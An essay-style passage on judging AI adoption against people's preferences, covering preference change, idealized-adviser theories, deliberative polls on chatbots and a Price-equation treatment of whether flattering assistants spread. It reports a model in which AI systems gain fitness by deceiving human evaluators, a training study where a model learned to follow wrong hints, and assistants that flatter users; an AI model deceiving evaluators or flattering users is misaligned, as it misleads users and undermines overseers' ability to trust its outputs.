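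When Sharma and colleagues searched Claude conversations for signs of harm, they also looked at how values changed. Their instructions for spotting distorted values required evidence that the user blamed the AI, such as by saying it had "talked" them "into" a moral position. This requirement stops researchers from treating every change they dislike as a distortion, but it also excludes anyone, like Clara, whom the AI has changed so thoroughly that they never object.

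Asking for consent beforehand avoids this problem. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, argue that people have preferences about how their preferences change, and that researchers should study them. In January, Clara might say she would hate to stop enjoying writing on her own. The man on the sofa might say he would love to become someone who enjoys running. Their answers distinguish two cases that had identical numbers, and each person judges their own case. Carroll and colleagues note that their model can't represent such wishes directly and suggest adding them.

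But consent gives the earlier self a lot of power. Carroll and colleagues imagine that Alice, who has health problems, tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to forget that and order fast food. She may be giving in to a craving, or she may have decided the rule was too strict. People are also bad at imagining tastes they don't have, so a teenager might refuse in advance to become someone who likes opera. In *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, Zinke argues that it is sometimes right to satisfy people by changing their preferences, and some of those people may not have agreed beforehand.

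Reversibility also matters, though it affects how much harm a mistaken adoption would do more than whether adoption was a mistake. If three months of writing alone would bring back all of Clara's old pleasure in it, she has risked less than if the pleasure were gone for good. Kanwal and Tran want AI systems to preserve people's future options, especially when the systems' estimates of what people want are uncertain. But Clara has little reason to go back to writing alone while she gives it only 3 points. And nobody objects to learning to read on the grounds that it is almost impossible to reverse.

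The most cautious test requires the earlier and later selves to agree. Carroll and colleagues call a policy unambiguously desirable if it is at least as good as having no AI by every set of values the person could come to have. A spelling checker worth 11 points to the earlier Clara and 9 to the later one would pass, because writing alone is worth 10 to the earlier Clara and 3 to the later one. AI drafting fails because the earlier Clara prefers writing alone. The test resembles Bernheim and Rangel's ranking, which also leaves two options unranked when a person's choices between them conflict.

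Critics of AI can use the agreement test too. Suppose that after a year Clara gives 6 points to writing alone and 5 to writing with AI, but keeps using AI because her editor now expects twice as many articles. She would rather write alone by both her old values and her new ones, so a critic can say that she adopted AI against her wishes without having to decide which set of values should count.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want designers to stop treating preferences as the target and instead build AI assistants that meet the standards of a good assistant, who lets a person's values grow and change without manipulating or restricting them. Society would have to agree on those standards. This seems like sensible advice for designers, but it doesn't measure what Clara wants, and someone still has to decide which changes count as manipulation.

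I think the best evidence for judging adoption is what people said beforehand about how they would be willing to change. What they said can be wrong, as the teenager's answer shows, but it comes from the people concerned, before AI use has affected their answers.

### A loss that nobody notices

The same problem could affect a whole society. *Gradual Disempowerment* argued that humans could lose influence over the economy, the state and culture. In *Memetic Capture*, Sahoo (2026) argues that losing influence over culture is the most dangerous of the three because people may not notice it. Workers know when they can't find a job, and citizens can see when their votes stop mattering. But Sahoo calls the loss of influence over culture self-concealing. Culture shapes what people value, so if AI changes a culture, it may also change the values by which people would have judged the change to be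 bad.

Clara's case shows how using AI could change the preferences used to judge it. If every writer changed as she did, writers surveyed at the end of the year would say they were happy with AI, and the objections from January would have disappeared without anyone answering them.

A lack of complaints can't count as evidence of a hidden loss. If people complain about AI's effect on culture, a critic can say that they see the harm, and if they don't, that the harm has already changed their values. Sahoo's definition of memetic capture makes this problem harder to avoid because it requires that humans can no longer recognize what AI has displaced, so nobody living in a fully captured culture could report the capture.

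People have noticed some cultural changes, though. Sahoo's own example of a change already under way is social media's effect on politics, which people often complain about. Most American adults also told pollsters in 2026 that AI was developing too fast. These reactions don't prove people would notice every loss, but they count against the idea that cultural change generally goes unnoticed.

Sahoo proposes an index of how far humans still control culture. It would track how much of the most popular work is made by humans, how often humans decide what to promote, how much people interact with one another instead of with AI, and how diverse the results are. None of these measures depends on how people say they feel, so a change in values wouldn't hide a fall in the index. But the index wouldn't show whether people wanted the fall. If listeners came to prefer AI-made music after hearing plenty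 of both, the human share would drop for a reason many of them might have accepted in advance.

### How to catch a hidden change

Researchers may be able to detect a hidden change in values if someone recorded the old ones. Suppose they ask 1,000 writers whether they would consider it a loss to stop enjoying writing alone. They then give a random half an AI writing assistant for a year, while the others go without. In each group of 500, 300 writers had said it would be a loss.

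| Of the 300 who said it would be a loss | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| No longer enjoy writing alone | 120 | 45 |
| Of those, say they have lost something | 10 | 30 |

This would be good evidence for a self-concealing loss, because AI appears to have ended the enjoyment of about 75 more writers, and hardly any of the 120 think they have lost anything. If 100 of the 120 had said they missed it, AI would have caused a loss but not hidden it. If the two groups had changed by the same amount, the claim would be wrong about this assistant and these writers.

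The group without AI is essential because people's answers change anyway. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two imaginary patients should get a kidney. The patients differed in things like how many children they had, how much they drank and how long they had waited. Six of the 60 pairs in each session came up repeatedly. Among the 404 people who completed at least three sessions over up to two weeks, answers to the repeated pairs changed about 6% to 20% of the time on average, and more often when the choice was hard. If Clara changes her mind after a year with AI, she might have done so without it.

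Keswani and colleagues also found that some people relied on fewer features of the patients as the sessions went on. These people may have been getting tired, or they may have worked out what mattered to them. The researchers couldn't tell which from the choices alone, so they recommend collecting people's reasons as well. A study of writers should do the same, because "I've stopped enjoying it" and "I've found something I enjoy more" could lead to the same ratings.

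An experiment on individuals may miss much of what worries Sahoo. Writers without an assistant would still read AI-written articles and talk to friends who use AI, so the culture around them would change too. Researchers could instead compare whole schools or towns that take up AI at different times, but groups with little exposure will become harder to find as AI spreads. Asking people now what they would regard as a loss takes little effort, and researchers can't collect those answers later.

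Sahoo proposes something similar. Randomly selected citizens would set binding rules for each type of cultural AI before companies could release it, and would meet again every 18 months. The first rules would record what people wanted before they had used the product, but later rules would come from people who had been living with it, so each revision could move a little further from the original without anyone seeing a large change. A simple safeguard would be to show each new assembly the first rules and the reasons for them, and ask it to explain every difference.

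## Can an idealized version of a person be the judge?

Clara's preference about whether to start writing with AI changed after she had done it for a year. Several writers have tried to settle conflicts between earlier and later preferences by asking what an idealized version of the person would prefer, but they idealize the person in different ways.

### Four ways to improve a person

In the 1970s, the economist John Harsanyi distinguished a person's manifest preferences, which her behavior shows, from her true preferences, which she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and was in a state of mind that helps people choose rationally. Harsanyi believed that each person's own preferences are the final test of what is good for her. He didn't think this obliged anyone to respect a choice she made out of ignorance or panic, because the corrected preference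 would still be hers. When adding up welfare across society, he also excluded preferences that come from sadism, envy or malice. That step goes beyond correcting mistakes, since a person could still have such preferences after learning all the facts and reasoning carefully.

In 1979 the philosopher Richard Brandt proposed a version he called cognitive psychotherapy. A person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as she can and at the moments when they matter, and her desire is rational if it survives. Suppose a man avoids phoning people because a teacher once mocked his voice. If he keeps reminding himself that nobody has laughed at it in thirty years and the aversion fades, it was irrational. Brandt allowed only logic and the facts available in the person's own time, without pressure or appeals to authority, which is supposed to keep other people's values out. But a desire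 from early childhood might survive any number of facts, and it would then count as rational however she acquired it.

In 1986, Peter Railton made the improved person an adviser to the actual one, because someone who already knew everything might not want to read. He gives an actual person, A, full information and unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and calls the result A+. He then asks A+ "what he would want his nonidealized self A to want", in a passage that appears in Metapsychology's *Facts, Values, and Norms*, a review of his essays.

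In Railton's example, a traveler named Lonnie feels ill and craves milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, his idealized version, knows this and would want Lonnie to want clear fluids. Railton thought a person's good must be something that person would find at least somewhat attractive if rational and aware, because otherwise it would be alien to them. He started from the person's own psychology to meet this requirement.

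Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, proposed in 2004 that a superintelligent AI should serve humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", which is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, had grown up closer together and were more like the people they wish they were. In his simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it holds a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, so an AI serving Fred's volition gives him box B. "Coherent" means that the AI acts only where people's extrapolated wishes agree. Yudkowsky wanted to stop programmers from imposing their morality on everyone, and to leave room for humanity's morality to improve.

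### Can one mind know every life?

Suppose Dora has talked to an AI companion every night for a year and has never had a close friend. An adviser who compares the lives open to her has to know what each is like, and the philosopher David Sobel argued in 1994 that a single mind probably can't. Reading about a life isn't enough, because some of its qualities are clear only to the person living it. But living several lives in a row changes the later ones. Sobel's example is an Amish life, part of which is not knowing the alternatives well. Someone who remembers living in a modern city can't learn what it is like to live without that knowledge. Similarly, an adviser who remembers decades of close friendship can't experience an evening with the AI companion as Dora does.

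A defender could have the adviser live each life, forget it before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end. Sobel doubts that this helps, because each life came with its own view of the others and nothing makes the verdict of someone who has just recovered all these memories correct. He also points out that such an adviser might see an ordinary human life much as we see life with severe brain damage, and might conclude that the actual person would be better off dead.

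Connie Rosati raised a related objection in 1995. Norlin (1995) explains in a review that, on the accounts she attacks, asking what is good for me means asking what my fully informed self would have me pursue. Rosati holds that a person's good must connect with what she cares about. But what someone can appreciate depends on her character. A shy person and an outgoing one experience the same party differently, and an adviser who could fully appreciate both experiences would have a character unlike either. Dora could reasonably ask why the opinion of someone so unlike her should determine what is good for her.

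Rosati also objects that these accounts identify a person with her current motives, even though she may have ideals that conflict with them. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that her ideals are among her motives, so the adviser can take them into account. This helps if Dora wants to become someone with close friends, but it helps less if she also wants to become someone who is content alone.

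A more modest reply is that the adviser needs to know only the few lives that Dora could realistically lead. People who have had both a companion app and close friends already compare the two, if imperfectly. Limiting the adviser to these lives makes her more plausible, but someone has to decide which ones she samples.

### How vivid is vivid enough?

Advisers who know the same facts can still disagree. In 1988, David Velleman argued against Brandt that how much a fact moves someone depends on how she represents it. Dora spends an hour a night with the app, which can be described as about 4% of her time or as nine 40-hour working weeks a year. A film of her smiling at her phone or of the empty chair across the table could also convey this fact. Brandt wanted her to picture the facts in an ideally vivid way, but that requirement doesn't determine which film she should watch.

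The adviser could look at every representation, but they would influence her judgment in different ways, and she would still have to decide how much weight to give each. Philosophers also disagree about what vividness is. *Two kinds of imaginative vividness* (2021) reports that the philosopher Amy Kind concluded we should stop relying on the notion. That debate is about whether imagination is a good source of knowledge, and an adviser who learns about other lives by imagining them needs it to be one.

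### Why improve anyone at all?

David Enoch asked in 2005 what justifies the improvements. We trust someone with a working watch to tell us the time because her answer is more likely to match the actual time. But these theories recognize no independent fact about what is good for Dora that an adviser could get right. Something is good for Dora because the adviser wants it for her, so it is unclear why a better-informed adviser should be a better judge. Enoch suspects that theorists add the improvements to avoid awkward results, such as milk being good for Lonnie.

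Sobel, who had himself argued against full-information accounts, replied to this objection in 2009. He held that information matters because it connects a desire to the option as it really is. Lonnie wants milk as a remedy, which it isn't. That seems a good reason to correct factual mistakes, but it doesn't justify other common improvements such as calmness or empathy, because a calm adviser doesn't necessarily know more about milk than a frantic one.

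Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, argues that Railton's theory has trouble achieving all its goals. Railton wants a person's good to consist of natural facts that don't depend on anyone's opinion, but also to rest on what that person would want.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith long treated some version of idealization as a best guess about the nature of value, but has since raised three worries about it. One is that it may be circular. If Dora's present attitudes determine how to improve her, she can't be mistaken about the method, and she may be torn about it anyway. If her improved attitudes determine the method, we need to know how to improve her attitudes before we can consult them. Accepting any method that the resulting Dora would endorse doesn't help, because a brainwashed Dora could endorse brainwashing.

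Another worry is indeterminacy. An adviser who read the same books in a different order might end up with different values, and no further fact would show which order was right. Carlsmith's last worry is passivity. Someone who always tries to want what her ideal self would want never makes up her own mind. Once she became that ideal self, she would still have to choose, with nobody left to consult.

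Carlsmith suggests that we can tolerate some indeterminacy, because a person's plausible ideal selves may still agree about a lot. For example, hardly any of them would want her to spend her life eating bricks. Dora can also treat these imagined selves as a crowd of advisers and decide which to trust. That may be good advice for Dora, but if an analyst decides for her, the judgment is partly the analyst's.

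### Two advisers for one user

Imagine two improved versions of Dora, both with her personality. One also knows vividly what loneliness is like, including how a thousand silent evenings would feel and how it feels to be ill with nobody to tell. She wants Dora to keep the app. The other knows vividly what human friendship is like, including how it feels to be teased by someone who has known her for twenty years, and to be needed in return. She wants Dora to delete the app and spend her evenings meeting people.

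Neither adviser has a false belief, and each knows something relevant that Dora doesn't. Suppose the relief from the app is worth 7 points, and the chance of friendship that it crowds out is worth 5. If *v*L and *v*F measure how vividly an adviser pictures loneliness and friendship, then

$$\text{case for keeping the app} = 7v_L - 5v_F$$

An adviser who pictures loneliness and friendship equally vividly, at 1 each, gets a score of 2 and favors the app. Doubling the vividness of loneliness raises the score to 9, while doubling that of friendship instead lowers it to −3. Giving one adviser both kinds of knowledge wouldn't settle the matter, because nobody has a unit for measuring vividness, and her verdict would change once friendship was more than 1.4 times as vivid to her as loneliness.

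An analyst who can choose the adviser after seeing which products have spread can therefore condemn or approve almost any of them. Suppose he can think of five reasonable idealizations, and each has an independent 50% chance of condemning a given product. The chance that at least one condemns it is

$$1 - 0.5^5 \approx 97\%$$

The chance that at least one approves is also 97%. Real idealizations would overlap, which lowers both figures, but an analyst who wants a particular conclusion can try more than five. The company that makes Dora's app can likewise choose to cite the adviser who knows about loneliness.

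### Limiting the analyst's freedom

To avoid switching advisers when he dislikes the answer, a critic could write down what the idealized adviser knows, and how she learned it, before looking at which products people have adopted. But he would still have to decide what she would think, so two critics could describe the same adviser, report opposite verdicts and have no way to find out who was right.

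Another option is to require several idealizations to agree. Dora's two advisers disagree about her app, so this rule gives no verdict on it. Both would condemn an app that kept her talking by falsely telling her that her acquaintances disliked her, because it would make her lonelier and also deprive her of possible friends. Agreement between varied advisers would be informative because it would rarely happen by chance. Five advisers who each had an independent 50% chance of condemning an app would be unanimous only about 6% of the time. But an analyst could fill the panel with near copies of one adviser, so the analyst should have to show that the advisers differ in ways that matter.

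Yudkowsky suggested also checking what he called distance, which is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as she is now. Fred's distance is short, because he would ask for box B as soon as he learned where the diamond was. If Dora could never follow an adviser's reasons, the adviser gives an analyst a much weaker basis for saying what she wants. The analyst can check this by explaining the reasons to her and seeing whether she accepts them.

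The most useful remedy is probably to treat the ideal only as a forecast of what real deliberation would produce. "An ideal Dora would give up the app" would then mean that most people in Dora's position would decide to give it up after hearing good evidence and discussing it with people who disagree. Deliberation goes further than an experiment that only supplies information, because participants also hear arguments and one another's experiences. It also eases Sobel's problem, because no one person has to know what both lives are like if the discussion includes someone who was lonely for years and someone with old friends.

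On this reading, the idealized person no longer has special authority. Real people get tired, defer to confident speakers and learn only some of the facts. If they deliberate and keep the app, a critic may still believe that a wiser Dora would have deleted it, but he can no longer present that belief as a finding about what she wants.

### A weekend of discussion about chatbots

In October 2023, Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a deliberative poll about how chatbots should treat people. In a deliberative poll, a representative sample takes a survey, studies balanced briefing materials, discusses them in small groups, questions experts and then takes the same survey again. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports the results for 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. These are some of the answers from the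 393 Americans.

| Proposal | In favor before | In favor after | Didn't know before | Didn't know after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots should offer only friendly companionship, not romance | 67.6% | 72.8% | 9.9% | 5.9% |
| Informed users may use chatbots as they like, including for romance | 37.1% | 36.6% | 10.0% | 9.4% |
| Users may use chatbots in any legal way, informed or not | 46.3% | 41.8% | 10.7% | 5.9% |
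| Chatbots should be as humanlike as possible, even if users aren't told | 23.4% | 18.7% | 7.9% | 2.7% |

Support for the limit on romance rose by 5.2 percentage points, but opposition barely changed, going from 13.3% to 13.2%. The net gain in support came from people who had started out undecided or in the middle. The average rating on a scale from 0 to 10 rose from 7.50 to 7.55, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An ordinary poll would have shown American opinion on this point to be much the same.

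The discussions changed minds more in some other cases. German support for letting informed users have romantic relationships with chatbots rose from 25.7% to 37.2%, though half of the Germans still opposed it. In all four countries, more people agreed afterwards that chatbots will make people feel less lonely, though the rise in Brazil was only 0.1 points. These results suggest that reflection doesn't always turn people against AI companions.

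Participants' views converged only to a limited extent. Gaps generally narrowed between people who had used chatbots and people who hadn't. But American men remained about 20 points more favorable than American women to letting people use chatbots for romance, and Americans under 45 remained much more permissive than older ones. These remaining gaps suggest that nobody should assume, without evidence, that people's ideal selves would agree. They don't prove that those selves would disagree, because a weekend is far short of ideal reflection.

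The participants were also self-selected. The polling firm interviewed 4,082 Americans, of whom 1,357 were interested and 393 finished. Chang and colleagues weighted the results to match the population, but weighting by age or education can't fully correct for participants' unusual willingness to spend a weekend discussing chatbots.

A newer poll found a bigger change after 319 Americans deliberated in November 2025 about glasses with built-in AI (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2026). Opposition to glasses that process everything around the wearer and decide for themselves what to record rose from 54.7% to 72.7%. Of that 18-point rise, 9.4 points correspond to a fall in "don't know" answers, 6.4 to a fall in neutral answers and only 2.2 to a fall in support, so deliberation may have helped people form opinions more than it reversed the ones they had. Even as opposition to these glasses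 grew, the share of people who thought AI had a positive impact on their lives rose from 38.2% to 47.2%.

These participants still fell far short of Railton's A+. The share who could define a chatbot hallucination (a false answer that a model presents as fact) rose from 38.4% to 55%, but the share who could say what kind of data language models use rose only from 12% to 13.4%. A control group answered both surveys without deliberating, but the published report compares the two groups' opinions only before the event, so some of the change may have come from outside news or from answering the same questions twice.

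People's opinions after deliberation can also depend on a product's design. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* describes another forum, held in November 2025, in which 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents. They were wary of using agents for medical or financial tasks, but were open to doing so with safeguards, such as requiring the agent to ask for approval before completing an action. A forecast about companion apps should therefore specify the app's features, since Dora might reject an app that messages her at midnight but keep one that waits for her to open it.

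Deliberation is expensive, so few such events involve more than a few hundred people. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI could make it much cheaper by summarizing opinions, translating and moderating discussions. They also warn that people tend to see a chatbot that agrees with them as unbiased, and that AI summaries can underrepresent minority views. These risks matter more when the discussion is about AI. The Stanford lab's platform already uses AI to help run its discussions, and a fifth of the participants in the glasses poll agreed that it sometimes tried to influence their group's opinions.

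The chatbot and glasses polls mostly asked what AI products should do or who should set the rules for them. Those questions are closer to a choice between worlds than to Dora's decision about her own evenings, and most respondents were probably not nightly users of a companion app. A critic who thinks Dora's ideal adviser would reject the app should instead predict what a few hundred nightly users would decide about their own use after a similar weekend.

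## How can a selection claim about AI be stated so that evidence could refute it?

If a few hundred nightly users of a companion app deliberated for a weekend and decided to give it up, that would be evidence that they don't want it, but it wouldn't explain why the app had spread. For a selection claim to be true, some trait of the app, such as flattery, must help it spread by more than people's wants can account for. An equation that George Price published in 1970 can express this condition exactly.

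### Price's equation

Suppose several AI assistants compete for users. Each has a share *q* of all use, a score *z* for some trait, and a growth factor *w*, which is its use at the end of a period divided by its use at the start. If the scores stay fixed, the average score can change only because some assistants grow faster than others. An assistant's share at the end is *qw*/*w̄*, where a bar means an average weighted by the starting shares. The change in the average score is therefore

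$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{\overline{wz}}{\bar w} - \bar z = \frac{\overline{wz} - \bar w\,\bar z}{\bar w} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar w}$$

This is the simplest form of Price's equation. The covariance, Cov(*w*, *z*), is positive when assistants with more of the trait tend to grow faster and negative when they tend to grow more slowly.

No data could contradict the Price equation, because it follows from the definitions of share, growth and average. Some biologists think this makes it empty. They have compared it to the old joke in which a footballer says his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side, as *Price's equation made clear* (Gardner, 2020) reports. Gardner replies that a child learning the game needs to know exactly this. On this view, the equation defines selection rather than predicting it. Nettle also grants that the equation is a tautology, but values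 it for separating change due to selection from change due to something else (*Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, 2020).

Both replies seem right, but they mean that Price's equation alone can't make a claim about AI testable. To test such a claim, someone also has to measure another quantity independently of growth.

### Splitting growth in two

The further quantity is the growth each assistant would have had if users had acted on the baseline. Call it *v*. With informed preference as the baseline, *v* is how fast an assistant's use would have grown if its users had had correct beliefs about it. Actual growth is *v* plus a remainder, *w* − *v*, so the change in the average trait also has two parts:

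$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(v, z)}{\bar w} + \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w - v,\, z)}{\bar w}$$

The selection claim is that an assistant's growth beyond what the baseline would have produced varies with the trait. For flattery, this means that more flattering assistants tend to exceed their baseline growth by more.

Here is an invented market with three assistants that start with equal shares.

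| Assistant | Flattery, *z* | Actual growth, *w* | Baseline growth, *v* | Remainder, *w* − *v* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 0 | 1.0 | 1.3 | −0.3 |
| Friendly | 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Fawning | 2 | 1.4 | 1.1 | +0.3 |

Average growth is 1.2 and average flattery starts at 1. The covariance of flattery with actual growth is 0.133, with baseline growth −0.067, and with the remainder 0.2. Dividing each by 1.2 gives

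$$0.111 = -0.056 + 0.167$$

Average flattery rises from 1 to 1.111. If users had acted on their informed preferences, the baseline here, it would have fallen to 0.944. A count of users would show only the rise.

Other values of *v* would refute the claim. If informed users had produced growth of 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4, the remainder would be zero for every assistant, and flattery would have spread as fast as informed users wanted. If they had produced 0.9, 1.2 and 1.5, the remainder's part would be −0.056, and informed users would have wanted more flattery than the market produced.

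The formula needs an adjustment when *v* and *w* have different averages. Suppose informed users would have used every assistant half as much, so that *v* is 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. The mix of assistants would change in the same way, but the formula would assign half of the 0.111 to the remainder. Dividing *w* and *v* by their own averages before subtracting makes the remainder's part zero. People in this market may still use twice as much AI as they want, but that is a claim about how much AI they use, not about flattery.

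This split is an illustration, not an established method, though parts of it have precedents. The closest is *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026), which models AI systems that design their own successors while people decide how much computing power each one gets. In one version, an AI's fitness is the sum of a part from real capability and a part from deceiving human evaluators. Harris proves that evolution then drives both parts towards the highest levels within reach, provided that fitness has an upper limit and every AI has some minimum chance of founding a line of exact copies of itself. Harris also models an AI's usefulness to people separately from its fitness. But Harris assumes that deception raises fitness, whereas the split leaves open whether flattery adds anything to growth beyond what users want.

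Other precedents divide selection differently. *The Price Equation Program* separates fitness into a part explained by a measured predictor, such as an inherited gene, and a remainder. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) has separate selection terms for organizations, their human members and their AI members. Animal breeders face a similar gap between the selection they intend and the selection they get, because the animals they pick don't all leave the same number of offspring. In a fish-breeding experiment, *Unidirectional response to bidirectional selection on body size II. Quantitative genetics* therefore weighted each chosen parent by its number of surviving offspring.

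We can't determine from theory alone whether selection favors what people want. In the model of *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, an AI system that helps people gives up some of its own growth, while its rivals also benefit from a thriving human population. Helpfulness spreads only if people direct their support to the systems that helped them and those systems still need it. Selection can favor helpful behavior or erode it, depending on how well people direct that support.

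### When flattery rises for another reason

The simple form of Price's equation assumes that each assistant's flattery stays the same, but companies update their products all the time. Suppose that during the same period every company makes its assistant 0.2 points less flattering. The full equation adds the average change in the scores, weighted by growth:

$$\Delta \bar z = 0.111 - 0.2 = -0.089$$

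Average flattery can fall even when the more flattering assistants grow faster. Nettle found the same pattern in a simulation of 1,000 singers over 20 generations. Learners favored the singers with the most complex songs but simplified the songs as they learned them, and songs became simpler overall. So we can't refute a selection claim by showing that the average fell, or establish it by showing that the average rose.

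A trait can also increase during training, before any customer chooses anything. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic and rewarded it only for correct answers. Each question came with a hint, an answer supposedly suggested by another person, and the researchers varied how often the hint was right. They then tested whether changing a wrong hint changed the model's answer.

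When the training hints had been right at least half the time, the model ended up following almost every wrong hint. When they had been right 25% of the time or less, the hints had almost no effect by the end of training. This makes sense because, with four options, a hint that is right 25% of the time is no better than a guess. The researchers never rewarded agreement with the hint itself, but where hints were often right, answers that matched them earned more rewards.

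Soubki and colleagues treated the model's possible answers as the population and the change in each answer's probability as its growth. Price's equation then reproduced the total change in hint-following to within 0.033 on a scale where 1 means following every wrong hint. They call this accounting rather than forecasting because they calculated each step from models they had already trained.

Something similar could happen in a market if the fawning assistant came preinstalled on a popular phone. The extra growth from preinstallation would show up as a covariance between flattery and the remainder, even if flattery attracted nobody. According to *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, equations of this kind can include too few factors or too many, as statistical models can. An equation that includes flattery but omits preinstallation has too few factors.

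Even if flattery had no effect on growth, ranking three assistants by growth would give the same order as ranking them by flattery one time in six, by chance alone.

Researchers could address both preinstallation and luck by randomly assigning many users to versions of one assistant that differ only in how much they flatter. Random assignment would also justify a causal reading of the result. *Causal attribution by the chain rule* discusses earlier work in which biologists connected such divisions of a change into parts to what would happen if someone intervened on one factor.

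### Two ways to make the claim untestable

A correct calculation doesn't show that the split means anything. Biologists argued for decades about whether altruism evolves because it helps relatives or because it helps groups. According to Gardner, Price's equation largely resolved the dispute by showing that the two theories divide the same covariance in different ways. Similarly, *w* = *v* + (*w* − *v*) is true for any *v*, so whether the split is meaningful depends on where *v* comes from.

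If an analyst reads *v* off adoption itself, then *v* = *w* and the remainder is zero for every assistant:

$$\operatorname{Cov}(w - w,\, z) = \operatorname{Cov}(0, z) = 0$$

If revealed preference is used as a definition, so that people prefer whatever they choose, then the claim that selection favors AI systems people don't prefer can't be true, whatever happens in the market. Treating fitness as a capacity to spread doesn't help, because estimating that capacity still means predicting what people will choose.

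An analyst who picks *v* after seeing the growth figures can instead make sure that the claim is never false. He chooses any positive number *k* and sets

$$v = w - k(z - \bar z)$$

The covariance of the remainder with the trait is then *k* times the variance of the trait. If *k* is positive, this covariance is positive whenever the assistants differ in flattery at all, regardless of the market figures. The invented baseline column in the table above follows this formula with *k* = 0.3, so an analyst who made up those numbers to condemn flattery would have got the same −0.056 and +0.167. A company defending its product could choose a negative *k* and reach the opposite conclusion.

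Nobody would use such a formula openly, but a critic who keeps changing which facts an informed user should know, or which idealized adviser to consult, is adjusting *v* with the same effect. To avoid this, researchers should choose a procedure for measuring *v* whose result they can't control, and commit to it before they see how fast each assistant grew.

### The baselines compared

The table takes the claim that people are adopting an AI system they don't want, and sets out how each baseline would test it.

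| Baseline | What researchers measure | What would refute the claim | Whose judgment it uses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revealed preference | What people pick from the options they have | Any adoption at all, so the claim is false by definition | The user's, at the moment of choosing | It can't separate wanting something from adopting it |
| Informed preference | What people pick after learning relevant facts, compared with a similar group that didn't learn them | Informed people adopt the system just as much | The user's, about facts that a researcher selected | Somebody has to choose the facts, and facts about AI go out of date |
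| Reflective endorsement | Whether people approve of their use after seeing an accurate record of it and thinking it over | Most users approve, however researchers describe the record | The user's, after thinking | Using AI may have shaped the approval |
| Idealized preference | What real users decide after long deliberation, as a stand-in for the ideal | Users who deliberate decide to keep the system | The analyst's, until real users deliberate | An analyst can pick the ideal adviser who agrees with him |
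| Choice between worlds | What people would pay, or need to be paid, for nobody to have the system | Users would need to be paid to lose it, even if everyone else lost it too | The users', about a world for everyone | Answers depend on what people imagine in its place and on whom researchers ask |

Informed preference is the easiest of these measurements to convert into *v*, since researchers can use the growth among people who have the facts. For reflective endorsement, they could ask people who have seen their own records how much use they would have wanted. If use of the fawning assistant went from 1 million hours to 1.4 million, and its users would have wanted only 1.1 million, then *v* is 1.1.

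Idealized preference gives no growth rate *v* until somebody turns the ideal into a forecast about real people. For example, the claim that a wiser user would stop using a fawning assistant doesn't predict how fast the assistant's use will grow or shrink.

A choice between worlds doesn't supply *v* either, because wanting nobody to have an assistant isn't a rate of growth. Researchers would have to value each assistant separately. Suppose that users would need $5 on average to accept a world without the blunt assistant, $1 for the friendly one, and would pay $3 to be rid of the fawning one. Write *m* for these values, which are 5, 1 and −3. The selection claim is then that

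$$\operatorname{Cov}(w, z) > 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \operatorname{Cov}(m, z) < 0$$

The claim is that more flattering assistants grow faster and that users place a lower value on everyone having them. It would be false if users valued the existence of the flattering assistant most, however much pressure each of them felt to keep up.

### What the parents' answers can test

In their experiments, Bursztyn and colleagues asked parents to bid for only one AI product, a subscription. No trait varied between AI systems, so nobody can calculate a covariance from the bids. To test whether competition favors AI that gives full answers, researchers would have to offer parents both an unrestricted chatbot and a tutor that gives only hints. The experiments do bear on a simpler claim, that the subscription spreads among families who don't want it, but whether they support that claim depends on which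 kind of preference counts as wanting it.

If the baseline is revealed preference, every parent who bid wanted the subscription by definition, so the bids can't show whether anyone was buying something unwanted. If the baseline is informed preference and the claim is true, parents who read about the harm to learning should bid much less. Most of the demand remained after the warning in both experiments, which counts against a strong version of the claim, though a single fact about maths scores hardly makes a parent fully informed.

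The experiments did not measure reflective endorsement. In the main experiment, 77.6% of parents agreed that AI tools would help their child now but worried about the long-term impact. A parent with this worry could still be glad, after a week's thought, that she bid. The bids and survey answers don't measure idealized preference either, because the parents didn't meet to study the evidence and argue about it.

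Whether the claim that most parents would prefer that no student used AI is true depends on what the parents have read. When parents chose between worlds, the claim was false for those who had read only about AI's benefits and true for those who had also read the warning. Chance is unlikely to explain either result. Anyone who uses this baseline therefore has to specify what the people choosing know.

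How researchers ask matters just as much. In a separate survey of 200 parents, a majority said they wouldn't let their child use AI if other teenagers didn't. Yet parents in the main experiment made substantial bids when they imagined only a fifth of other teenagers using it. These results don't strictly conflict, since a fifth is not zero. But the survey suggests that most families use AI to keep up with others, while the bids suggest that a good deal of demand would remain even with little pressure to do so.

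### What a testable claim must name

Gardner identifies four elements in any case of selection: the unit that multiplies, the group of competing units, the character that changes, and the kind of success that drives the change. For AI, the first two make up the population, the third is the trait, and the fourth is the growth to measure. A selection claim about AI also needs a baseline, a date and a result that would refute it.

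A critic might fill in all six for flattery as follows. A company would randomly assign new users one of three versions of its assistant and tell a random half of each group how often their version sides with people who are in the wrong.

| What the claim names | Example |
|---|---|
| Population | The three versions, and US adults who start using the assistant for personal advice |
| Trait | In how many of 100 written disputes a version sides with a user whom independent judges consider wrong |
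| Baseline | Informed preference, with that number as the relevant fact |
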